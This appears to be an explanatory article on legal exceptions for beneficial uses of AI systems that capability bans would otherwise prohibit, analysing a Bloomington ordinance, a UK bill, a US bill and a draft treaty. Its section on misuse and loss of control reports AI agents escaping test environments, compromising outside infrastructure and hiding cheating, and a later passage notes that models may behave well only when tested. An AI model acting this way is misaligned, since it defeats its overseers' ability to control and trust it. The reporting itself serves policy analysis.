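# Beneficial-use exceptions to bans on AI systems with dangerous capabilities

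## What it means to bar an AI system by its capabilities

A capability ban makes it illegal to build, release or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do certain things, whatever the operator's purpose. Legislators proposed several such bans in 2026, mostly on "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. A capability ban could also cover narrower dangers, such as the ability to help with biological weapons.

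These bans also cover useful systems, because many of the banned abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A chemist who understands how a toxin attaches to a cell, for example, can work on an antidote or on a worse toxin. A beneficial-use exception is any legal route for lifting a ban because of a benefit. Such exceptions are common outside AI. For example, the same laws that allow doctors to give patients morphine send street dealers to prison for selling it.

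### From a measurement to a prohibition

A capability ban works in three steps, and the first is measurement. Evaluators give the system tasks related to the danger, or compare how well people do with and without its help. They then compare the result with a dangerous-capability threshold, a stated level of ability above which the rule treats an AI system as dangerous. Where testing is slow or costly, a legislature can instead use a proxy, a quantity that tends to rise with ability and is easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. A proxy is cheap to measure and hard to dispute, but it can fail to catch a dangerous system, since a small specialised model may be dangerous in its field after very little training computation.

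The next step is designation, the legal act that classifies a system as above the threshold and therefore subject to the ban. A statute can make designation automatic for any system that scores above the threshold, or it can let an agency decide after reviewing the test results. Either way, designation gives the developer notice and gives a court something definite to review. Once designated, the system is a barred system, which nobody may lawfully build, release or run, although some bans prohibit only one or two of these activities.

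In November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed an ordinance against distributing or deploying superintelligence within city limits. It covers technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city could not currently enforce it because experts disagree about where that threshold lies. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against "drugs that are too strong" and asked how anyone would know. Drug laws avoid this problem because they list substances by name, and designating specific AI systems would avoid it in the same way.

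Without that step, whoever enforces the law has to do the measuring. The conservative outlet RedState argued in *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) that an officer who saw the app open on a business computer could not tell whether the software behind it broke the law. In a statement that WBIW printed in *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), the mayor asked how the city would identify violations and called the potential need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling". Rollo answered that enforcement had never been the point. He wanted hundreds of cities to pass similar laws and so push higher legislatures to act. That may be sound politics, but a laboratory or hospital under such an ordinance could not find out whether it needed an exception.

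### Rules against uses and rules against unreasonable risk

Instead of barring a system by its capabilities, a legislature can forbid particular uses of it. The European Union's AI Act does this in its list of prohibited practices, which bans AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring, but leaves the same techniques lawful for other work. RedState preferred this kind of rule for Bloomington, arguing that if a business uses an AI tool to take money under false pretences, the police can investigate the fraud. Beneficial uses such as treating patients need no exception under such a rule because it doesn't forbid them. The approach suits harms that a society can absorb once and then punish. It suits an engineered epidemic much less well, and if a system does harm that no user intended, there may be no forbidden purpose to prosecute.

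A legislature can also forbid conduct that creates an unreasonable risk. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have stopped developers from releasing a large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. American lawyers often explain "unreasonable" through a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if

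B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution is to leave an AI system switched off, B includes whatever good the system would have done. Suppose that leaving it off would cost 200 lives, and that running it carries a chance of one in 10,000 of an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, and running the system is reasonable. Raise the chance to one in 1,000 and the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so running it is negligent. An estimate of such a probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is one reason to prefer a fixed threshold. Under the Hand formula, though, benefit already sits inside the test. The question of an exception arises only when the rule has shut benefit out.

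A complete ban on AI systems with a given capability is a categorical rule, meaning that it applies to every member of a class without weighing the facts of each case. A case-by-case regime is at the other end of the scale, with an authority weighing the risk and benefit of each system or use before it decides. Most laws fall somewhere between. A ban with a short list of permitted purposes is near the categorical end, while a ban with a licensing office that handles many applications is closer to the case-by-case end.

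Bloomington's ordinance was categorical, covering "any Superintelligence for any purpose" in the wording that RedState quoted from a supporter's post. RedState also described an exception, which required scientists to agree with 99.9999 percent certainty that the technology was safe and then more than 95 percent of registered voters to approve it. Indiana Public Media reported that the council had removed the voter requirement by amendment. Both versions required proof of safety, so a system could not have qualified on its medical benefits, however large.

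### Where a benefit can enter

A hypothetical case makes the options easier to compare. A company has built a biomedical AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a chain of tasks by itself, and keeps the model on its own servers. The agent designs antibodies, as well as proteins that bind to toxins and neutralize them. Evaluators find that the same skill would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The agent's score exceeds the threshold, so the authority designates it and the company switches it off.

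Some months later, a bacterial infection that kills through a toxin spreads across a region that is running short of antitoxin. A group of hospitals asks to use the agent to design a substitute. They would send in data on the toxin and get back candidate proteins, which a laboratory would still have to make and test. The benefit is likely but not certain, and it shrinks with each week of delay. Design tools below the threshold are still legal, but they are slower and less accurate.

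The hospitals' need could count at six points in the life of the ban.

| Point of entry | How it works | Who weighs the benefit | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the class | The threshold leaves useful systems below the line | Legislature | On writing the law |
| Exemption | A clause in the rule takes certain purposes, quantities or users outside the ban | Legislature | On writing the law |
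| Licence | An authority gives a named applicant permission, usually with conditions | Authority | Before the use |
| Vetted-user access | A model's restricted abilities open only to people or bodies whose identity and purpose someone has checked | Authority or developer | Before the user gets in |
| Beneficial-use defence | The accused pleads that the benefit justified the act | Court | After the breach |
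| Sentence | The court convicts but punishes lightly | Court | After conviction |

Only the exemption, the licence, vetted-user access and the defence are exceptions in the strict sense. A narrow definition isn't one because the ban never applied, and a light sentence isn't one because the hospitals are still convicted.

Sponsors of bans on superintelligence tend to protect beneficial AI by leaving it out of the definition of what is banned. Rollo told a council meeting that the technology he wanted to ban was "emphatically not" what local businesses and Indiana University were using, as Askins (2026) reported in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI drafted the UK's bill against superintelligence, similarly argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*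 that a national ban can leave AI for defence, science and economic competitiveness untouched. This approach works as long as the useful systems and the dangerous ones are different systems. It doesn't help the hospitals, because the agent they want has the capabilities that the ban covers. It also requires a definition clear enough for people to tell which systems are banned, and Thomson objected partly that an unclear prohibition could drive away researchers and investors whom the sponsor never meant to affect.

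The timing in the last column involves a trade-off between giving hospitals certainty and knowing the facts. A legislature that writes an exemption gives hospitals certainty, but it has to guess years ahead which uses will deserve one. A court that hears a defence knows what happened in the outbreak, but by then the hospitals have had to break the law based on a prediction of how a judge would see it, and a cautious hospital lawyer will advise against that. Licences and vetted access fall in between, and their weakness is that checking takes time.

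Officials can also decline to enforce a ban. In a memo to his colleagues that RedState quoted, Rollo noted that the ordinance "gives the city complete enforcement discretion". A sympathetic city attorney could use such a clause to avoid acting against the hospitals. But nobody can plan on that leniency, and the company that holds the model would also have to trust it.

### Misuse and loss of control

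How much any of these routes can achieve depends on the kind of danger the ban is meant to prevent. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a system to do harm. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that a system itself acts harmfully, whoever is using it, and nobody can stop it.

Knowing who the user is helps a great deal against misuse. The biological-weapons threshold in the hospital case exists because a malicious person might ask the agent for a toxin. Hospitals with known staff and a documented outbreak are very unlikely to do that. If the model stays on the company's servers and the company logs every request, an exception for the hospitals adds little danger beyond the chance that someone steals the model or a hospital employee's password.

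Loss of control is different, because a user's good character does not determine what the system does. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped controlled test environments and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The agents were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The exercise was a safety test run by the developer's own staff, whom any vetting scheme would have approved.

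Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. Mondaq traces that case to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that left the models with internet access, so part of the fault was human. People regained control in both cases, so neither amounts to loss of control in the full sense. But the incidents show that a trusted operator with a good purpose is not a sufficient safeguard for an agent of this kind. The conditions that matter are what the system can reach, who watches it, and how quickly someone can shut it down.

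Bans on superintelligence are mainly meant to prevent loss of control, and the definition in the UK bill is based on a system's capability to neutralise or circumvent human authorities. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay, contrasts such systems with nuclear weapons, which remain tools in human hands, and describes superintelligence as an agent pursuing its own objectives. If that is right, an exception for beneficial use makes little sense, because the system would pursue its own objectives rather than the hospitals'. A critic can reply that a system able to evade control may not tend to do so, and that strict confinement might let people use it safely. The central disagreement is whether confinement would hold, and the July escape from a test environment is a reason not to assume it would.

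The hospitals' agent raises both concerns. Its threshold score measures only how much it could help a poisoner, so an authority weighing the hospitals' request would need separate evidence on whether the agent would keep to its task when left to run for days.

### Bans in force

No country appears to have a capability ban in force as of December 2026. A private member's bill has been before the UK Parliament since 8 September. In the US, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described a ban as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* on 3 September. A US government order in June 2026 used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, which is narrower than a ban on a class of systems.

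Bloomington came closest to enacting a ban. Its council passed the ordinance 7–0 on 4 November, with two members absent. Mayor Thomson announced on 19 November that she would not sign it. Indiana law treats an unsigned ordinance as vetoed, so Bloomington has no ban unless the council overrides her. Askins reported that the council could do so with six votes at its 2 December meeting. More members than that had voted for the ordinance, but after the veto Rollo spoke of working with the mayor on a version she might sign.

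## Bans on dangerous AI systems in current bills and treaty drafts

Under the bill before the UK Parliament, a person who sets out to develop a superintelligent AI system commits a crime, and the bill expressly rules out the defence that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind". This rule applies to only one of several offences, and other clauses give a court or a minister some discretion to consider what a system is good for. American bills and a draft treaty handle beneficial uses differently, mostly by giving an agency the power to approve particular systems or fields.

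### The text of the UK bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for a bill (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped the campaign group behind the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

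The clause numbers and wording below come from ControlAI's May draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which does not seem to match the introduced text exactly. Clause 3 of the draft refers to a system's "capabilities", while Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq both quote the introduced version as having "capability". That change has no legal effect, but the drafters may have changed other clauses too. They had some reason to, since clause 20 of the draft attaches a penalty to a subsection that contains no offence.

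Clause 3 defines superintelligence as any AI system that could do "serious damage" to national security because it can overpower, replace, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The ban applies whatever the operator's purpose. The draft also provides no process for an agency to designate a system as superintelligent, so a developer who wrongly judged that a system fell outside the definition would learn of the mistake from a jury's verdict.

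Since nobody is known to have built such a system, most of the draft's practical effect would come from its rules on precursors. Clause 5 lists four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money or credit
- developing high-risk technology, including chemical and biological weapons

Under clause 5, a skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", with no person meaningfully directing the material steps. A tool that helps a biologist design a toxin therefore falls outside the clause, however much it helps, if it cannot do the work by itself. An agent that could do the whole job is covered even if a scientist supervises each run, because the test is what the system could do without the scientist.

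### An intended benefit is no defence

Clause 7 creates the main offence. Clause 7(1)(a) makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or to facilitate its development, and 7(1)(b) makes it a crime to engage in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Facilitating includes any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, so a company that deliberately trains a model to be better at hacking could commit the intentional offence even if it is not trying to develop superintelligence.

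Under clause 7(3), it is no defence to the intentional offence that the accused intended the work to produce benefits, that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The last exclusion matters to medical researchers because a dangerous capability is often a by-product of research with another aim.

Sobel explained this strictness when he presented the bill to the Commons. Pinsent Masons reported him as saying that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" that people could not use as a tool. On that view, the developer's purpose does not matter, because the danger comes from the system. There is also a practical reason not to accept intended benefit as a defence, which is that almost every company the drafters have in mind could claim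 it. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and its competitors describe their aims in similar terms.

But clause 7(3) covers only "an offence under subsection (1)(a)". It does not mention the reckless offence, the offence of deploying or operating a superintelligent system (clause 9), or the offence of automating AI research (clause 14). A defendant could argue that the drafters knew how to rule out a benefit defence and chose to do so only for the subsection (1)(a) offence, an inference courts sometimes draw. This argument would help only a defendant who had another legal basis for pleading benefit, such as the common-law defence of necessity, because the draft provides no benefit defence for clauses 9 and 14.

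### Recklessness and the reasonable person

A defendant has more arguments available under the reckless offence. Under clause 8, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that their activities could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and they either failed to consider it properly or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. To apply that test, a court has to decide when a reasonable person would go ahead, which is hard to do without considering what the defendant stood to achieve.

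English criminal law already works in much the same way. In *R v G* (2003), a criminal damage case, the House of Lords held that a person who knows of a risk is reckless if taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation knowingly risks the patient's life, but is not reckless if the operation offers the patient a good enough chance. A biomedical company could similarly argue that, although it knew training its agent on toxins might advance a precursor skill, a reasonable developer facing an outbreak would have done the same.

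A prosecutor could reply that clause 8(4) requires the court to consider the accused's extra precautions, how foreseeable the risk was, and any failure to act on warnings, but not benefit. The list does not exclude other matters, but a judge would notice that the same drafters had rejected benefit outright one clause earlier. The prosecutor could also argue that the potential harm is so large that a reasonable person would hardly run a substantial risk of someone creating a system able to overpower the state, however many patients might be cured.

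The company's argument is stronger if it only facilitated the development of superintelligence. Under clause 8(2), the court presumes a substantial risk whenever the accused's activities have led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. A protein-design agent could trigger that presumption while contributing almost nothing to superintelligence, and its benefit in an outbreak might be large. On those facts, a reasonable person might well proceed. Benefit can therefore count under clause 8, but mainly for people whose work was never likely to produce superintelligence.

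Whether the company could use this argument would depend on the prosecutor's choice of charge. The company trained its agent on purpose, so the prosecutor could allege the intentional offence, and clause 7(3) would then bar the argument. The company's best answer would be to deny that it committed the offence, claiming that it designed the training to produce antitoxins and so the activity was not "designed to" improve any weapons skill. The prosecutor would reply that the two skills are the same, and would cite the exclusion for work that was an adjunct to other research. The draft does not settle the point. Either charge carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for an individual.

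### Precautions, automated research and punishment

Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions that developers must take to avoid improving precursor skills. One is filtering training data, which could mean that a biomedical developer has to remove the toxin research that makes its antitoxin designs accurate. A developer that disobeys commits an offence, punishable by a fine, only if it has no "reasonable excuse". English courts interpret that phrase according to the facts, and an outbreak could plausibly qualify.

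However, under clause 8(3), the same breach is enough to establish reckless disregard if it is materially connected with the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary. The clause makes no exception for a developer with a reasonable excuse, so a company could have a good defence to the minor offence and the breach could still prove much of the major one.

Benefit might also influence the regulations, though only indirectly. Before making regulations, the Home Secretary must give Parliament evidence or reasoning that they restrict no more activity than the threat requires. The burden on each developer must also be proportionate to the risk that the developer's work will improve a precursor skill. These requirements protect harmless research but give no extra protection to research that is both risky and valuable.

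Clause 14 bans work on automated AI research, meaning AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research and development with "material autonomy". The ban could apply to a biomedical agent that plans experiments, collects the results and retrains its own model on them. The clause has no reasonable-excuse defence or reasonable-person test, and the maximum penalty is again life imprisonment. A developer can comply by having a person approve the objectives and methods before each material stage, which slows the medical project but allows it to continue.

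Clause 17 directs the sentencing court to consider the offender's role and seniority, their efforts to limit the risk, and their cooperation with the authorities. The list does not include any good that the system did, although English judges can generally consider mitigating factors that a statute does not name. Even if the sentence is lenient, the court must order the forfeiture and destruction of everything relevant to the offence, including training data, research records and the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), except material that investigators or prosecutors need.

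Individuals who share responsibility for a company's offence are guilty of it too. Clause 22 gives them a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This protects a technician whose employer misled her, but not a scientist who understood the agent's dangers and improved it to save patients. The draft also applies to people who work for the government, since it expressly binds the Crown.

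### The hospitals' agent under the UK bill

The hospitals in the earlier example face less legal risk than the severity of clause 7 suggests, because the draft mainly punishes development and they want to use an existing agent. The company that supplies them faces more risk.

| What happens | Clause | Likely legal position | Can the outbreak count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals use the existing agent | 9 | Lawful, unless the agent meets the definition of superintelligence | No need for it to |
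| The company trains the agent to design better antitoxins | 7(1)(a) | An offence if the court finds that the training was "designed to" improve a precursor skill | No |
| A prosecutor treats the same training as reckless | 7(1)(b) and 8 | Depends on what a reasonable person would have done | Probably, within limits |
| The company keeps toxin research that it should have filtered out | 13 | An offence without a reasonable excuse | Yes, as the excuse |
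| The agent retrains itself with no human approval | 14 | An offence | The draft provides no way |
| The Home Secretary orders the company to switch the agent off | 29 | Binding for up to six months, and renewable | Yes, before the order and at each renewal |

The last row shows the most likely way for the hospitals to lose the agent. Under clause 29, the Home Secretary can give a company an emergency direction if he or she reasonably believes that a precursor skill in its system has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. This applies even if the company has broken no law. The Home Secretary must first consider how severe and imminent the risk is, whether less restrictive measures would be adequate, and how the direction would affect the company's lawful activities, which include supplying hospitals. The company could propose to keep the agent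 on its own servers, open it only to the hospitals and log every request. The Home Secretary could then write those terms into the direction.

This is the closest the draft comes to case-by-case review, but it is a weak form. The hospitals have no right to apply, the minister has no deadline for answering them, and the draft sets out no appeal. If the company refused to switch the agent off, it could still plead a reasonable excuse, but a court might reject it.

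The hospitals might also turn to a foreign company. Under clause 38, such a company commits no offence through activities it carries out wholly outside the UK, so it could develop a better agent there. To address this, clause 32 requires the government to seek a treaty. The clause lists what the treaty should contain, including a worldwide prohibition, restrictions on precursors, and inspections, but it does not list an exception for beneficial use.

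### The UK government's refusal

The government declined to back the bill on the day Sobel presented it. Ministers were instead exploring narrower measures against national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and pursue an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan.

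The UK government's position resembles that of the previous year. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that people must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but also that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Beneficial systems need no exception under this approach, because no law bars a system for its capabilities. The weakness is that a dangerous system would also face only those existing rules until ministers agree on something stronger. In October 2026, the government was struggling to settle how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

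Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that ministers also rejected a "kill switch" for turning off an AI model in an emergency. Clause 29 would create something similar. The government has therefore rejected both the part of the bill that most favors beneficial use and the part that most restricts it.

Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law because private members' bills rarely pass without government support. The Commons scheduled its second reading for 13 November. On 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP. If that was the first such debate, MPs presumably did not debate Sobel's bill on the 13th. Sobel presented the bill partly as a way to pressure the government, writing in PoliticsHome that it would compel the government "to reckon with the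 threats on our doorstep".

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules under which development could resume. A system's benefits could count in its favor if it has to go through the department, but they are unlikely to exempt it from the permanent ban.

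Sanders and Casar narrowed the permanent ban on superintelligence before they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from 3 September, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some general-purpose models already in use arguably meet that definition. The sponsors' later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems that could disempower humanity. The narrower definition leaves more useful systems outside the ban without the need for an exception.

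Systems below that line would still face the pause if they were trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that once the department had its rules in place, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute such models and approval to deploy them. Whether a medical benefit would count under this licensing system depends on the criteria for approval. The sponsors' summary describes the purpose of the reviews as "safe and secure development and deployment", which does not suggest that benefit could make up for danger. Neither the summary nor the press release mentions a beneficial-use exception, though documents that short could easily omit one.

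Whether the hospitals could use their agent to design an antitoxin depends largely on how the bill treats biological weapons, which Casar has described in two ways. In the press release he referred to halting dangerous capabilities, "such as the capacity to develop biochemical weapons". A ban on that capacity would stop the hospitals, because their agent has it. On a press call, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he described a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, which would still allow the hospitals to design an antitoxin. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. Removing this one might ruin the agent for medical work, which relies on the same skill.

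Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide reported that the penalties apply to certain company decision-makers, and people outside companies, who break the law recklessly. American courts often use the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, which is consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. If that definition applied to the bill, a defendant could argue that an outbreak justified the risk, much as under clause 8 of the UK draft.

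Some of the bill's supporters accept that a ban would give up real benefits. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). He was objecting to the gamble, so evidence that the benefits were larger than people thought would not be enough to answer his objection.

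Landes reported that the House and Senate versions of the bill were in committee after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their party's majorities should help them get a hearing, but President Trump could veto the bill. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reported.

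### A draft treaty with room for medicine

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits the computation used to train AI systems. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them.

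The cap is a tenth of the level that Landes gives for the American pause, and low enough to affect biology. EvolutionaryScale, a US company, reported in 2024 that it had trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. A ban at this level based on computation alone would have stopped that project, even though ESM3 is not a superintelligence.

MIRI's draft treaty allows for beneficial uses through carve-outs. The treaty's technical body could authorise activities in fields that the agreement's officials consider safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and could let them exceed the cap under its oversight. This works more like a licence than an exemption, because a medical developer cannot exceed the cap until the body authorises it. It also suits the treaty's main purpose, since MIRI is chiefly concerned with loss of control, and a model that can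 only design proteins is unlikely to escape human control. The approach is consistent with the view, common among supporters of a ban, that narrow AI can supply the benefits.

The hospitals' agent is a harder case because it is a medical technology in a field that is not safe. An official who considered only loss of control might approve it, but one who also considered misuse might not. If the company had trained the agent before the treaty took effect, the hospitals might not need approval, since the treaty is meant to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe. The treaty is still a research group's proposal, and no government appears to have adopted it as a negotiating text.

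### Unreasonable risk in California and New York

Two American state bills left room to consider a model's benefits within the prohibition itself, by banning only activity that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. California's SB 1047 applied this test to models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 operations to train. It covered their release and any use beyond training, testing and legal compliance. The critical harms it was meant to prevent included mass casualties from a biological weapon. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, similarly prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

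Neither bill defined "unreasonable". Courts would probably have turned to negligence law, where benefit counts, as it does in the Hand formula. A company supplying the hospitals could have argued that giving access to a few known users added little risk and promised a large benefit. It would not have needed permission, which would have helped in an outbreak, and if it guessed wrong, it could have faced civil penalties but not prison. However, it would have had to predict how a court would judge the risk, perhaps after a disaster had made the risk look obvious.

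The hospitals' agent might have fallen outside both bills anyway, because a specialised biological model can be much smaller and cheaper than the models they covered. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones. Although the bill left room for weighing benefits, he also objected that it could curtail innovation that serves the public good.

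Neither clause is law. California enacted a different statute, SB 53, in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the deployment ban and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both statutes, a developer that has met its reporting duties can release a model without showing that the benefits outweigh the risks.

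## When a benefit would count as overriding

Under clause 8 of the UK draft, and under the "unreasonable risk" tests that California and New York considered, a court would have to decide whether a benefit justified a risk. None of these texts explains how. The simplest standard is expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability. By that standard, a benefit overrides a ban if

p × (B − A) > r × H,

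where B is the benefit if the use succeeds, A is the part of it that the best lawful alternative would supply anyway, p is the probability of success, r is the probability of harm that the use adds, and H is the size of the harm. This is the Hand formula from the applicant's side, since the left-hand side is what people lose if the system stays switched off.

### What a claimant has to show

Suppose the toxin outbreak kills 300 people a week, and the hospitals expect the company's agent to produce a working antitoxin ten weeks before the lawful design tools could. The extra benefit is 3,000 lives. The antitoxin may save many more people after that, but one made with the lawful tools would have saved them too. If the agent has a 40 percent chance of success, the hospitals can claim an expected benefit of 1,200 lives. They lose little if it fails, because they can run the lawful tools at the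 same time.

An authority should expect applicants to overestimate p, the chance that the benefit materializes, and underestimate A, what lawful tools could achieve instead. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never win approval, so a promising computer design is unlikely to become a treatment. Lawful tools also improve, so a strong application may become weak within months.

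Added risk means only the risk caused by the use. The agent would be on the company's servers, where a thief could steal it, even if the hospitals didn't use it, so only the extra danger from their accounts, staff and requests counts against their use. But if the company would otherwise have deleted the agent, the whole risk of keeping it counts.

Most of that risk falls on the potential victims of a biological weapon, who never agreed to it, unlike a patient who accepts the side effects of an experimental antitoxin. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that if everyone had to give informed consent, each person would hold a veto, and no project that affected many people could go ahead. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which voters understand the risk. No hospital can organise such an election during an outbreak. An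 authority could partly allow for the lack of consent by giving extra weight to the lives of people who hadn't agreed to the risk. If it counted each of those lives ten times, the hospitals' use would have to be ten times safer.

The break-even risk is the highest added probability of harm at which the use is still worthwhile. It equals the expected benefit divided by the size of the harm.

| Expected lives saved beyond the lawful alternative | Break-even risk of an attack that kills 1 million | Break-even risk of the death of all 8 billion people |
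|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (the hospitals) | 0.12 percent | 0.15 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 percent | 1.25 in a million |
| 170,000 (about one day's deaths worldwide) | 17 percent | 21 in a million |

An authority can roughly judge the risk of the attack. If users are known and requests are logged, the hospitals plausibly add less than a 0.12 percent chance of a million deaths. The figures for human extinction are much harder to use.

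### Why nobody can measure a risk of one in a million

A use that should save 10,000 lives but might kill everyone passes the test only if the added risk is below 1.25 in a million. To be 95 percent confident of that from testing alone, evaluators would need about 2.4 million trials without a catastrophe (roughly three divided by the risk). Each trial would have to be as long and as varied as the real use.

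In practice, evaluators look for a warning sign, such as an attempt to escape from a test environment. If one escape in 1,000 would end in catastrophe, about 2,400 trials without that sign would be enough. But the one-in-1,000 rate is a guess, and most of the apparent precision of the 2,400 figure comes from it.

Aviation regulators do work with smaller probabilities. They expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers show this without flying a billion hours, by measuring how often each part fails and calculating how often several independent parts would fail together. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, and a fault in a model can defeat several safeguards at once if the model is capable enough to work around them.

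Häggström adds two objections to current safety tests. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators then have to trust the model to trust the result, which is circular.

A theoretical argument could in principle replace testing, but it might contain an undetected mistake. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, physicists calculated that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. They were right, but they acknowledged in their report the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In 1954, American weapons designers predicted that a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. An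 argument with a one in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake like that cannot by itself establish that a risk is as low as one in a billion.

The burden of proof therefore decides most cases in which extinction is a serious possibility. The application fails if the applicant must prove that the risk is below 1.25 in a million, but succeeds if the authority must prove that it is higher. Häggström would put the burden on developers. So would Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, who supports prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and the public consents, in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. That seems right, since developers know most about their systems and gain most from approval. But it can make case-by-case review a flat ban in effect. No laboratory could have met the original exception in Bloomington's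 ordinance, which required 99.9999 percent certainty. That allowed a doubt of one in a million, almost the same as the standard here.

A more workable rule would require the applicant to show why the route to catastrophe is closed. The hospitals could argue that the agent runs on an isolated machine, returns only protein sequences, and stops after each request. The authority could then use ordinary evidence to weigh the remaining risk of misuse. It should still require the benefit to exceed the risk by a wide margin, because its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten and because small risks add up over many approvals.

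### Bostrom's argument for accepting large risks

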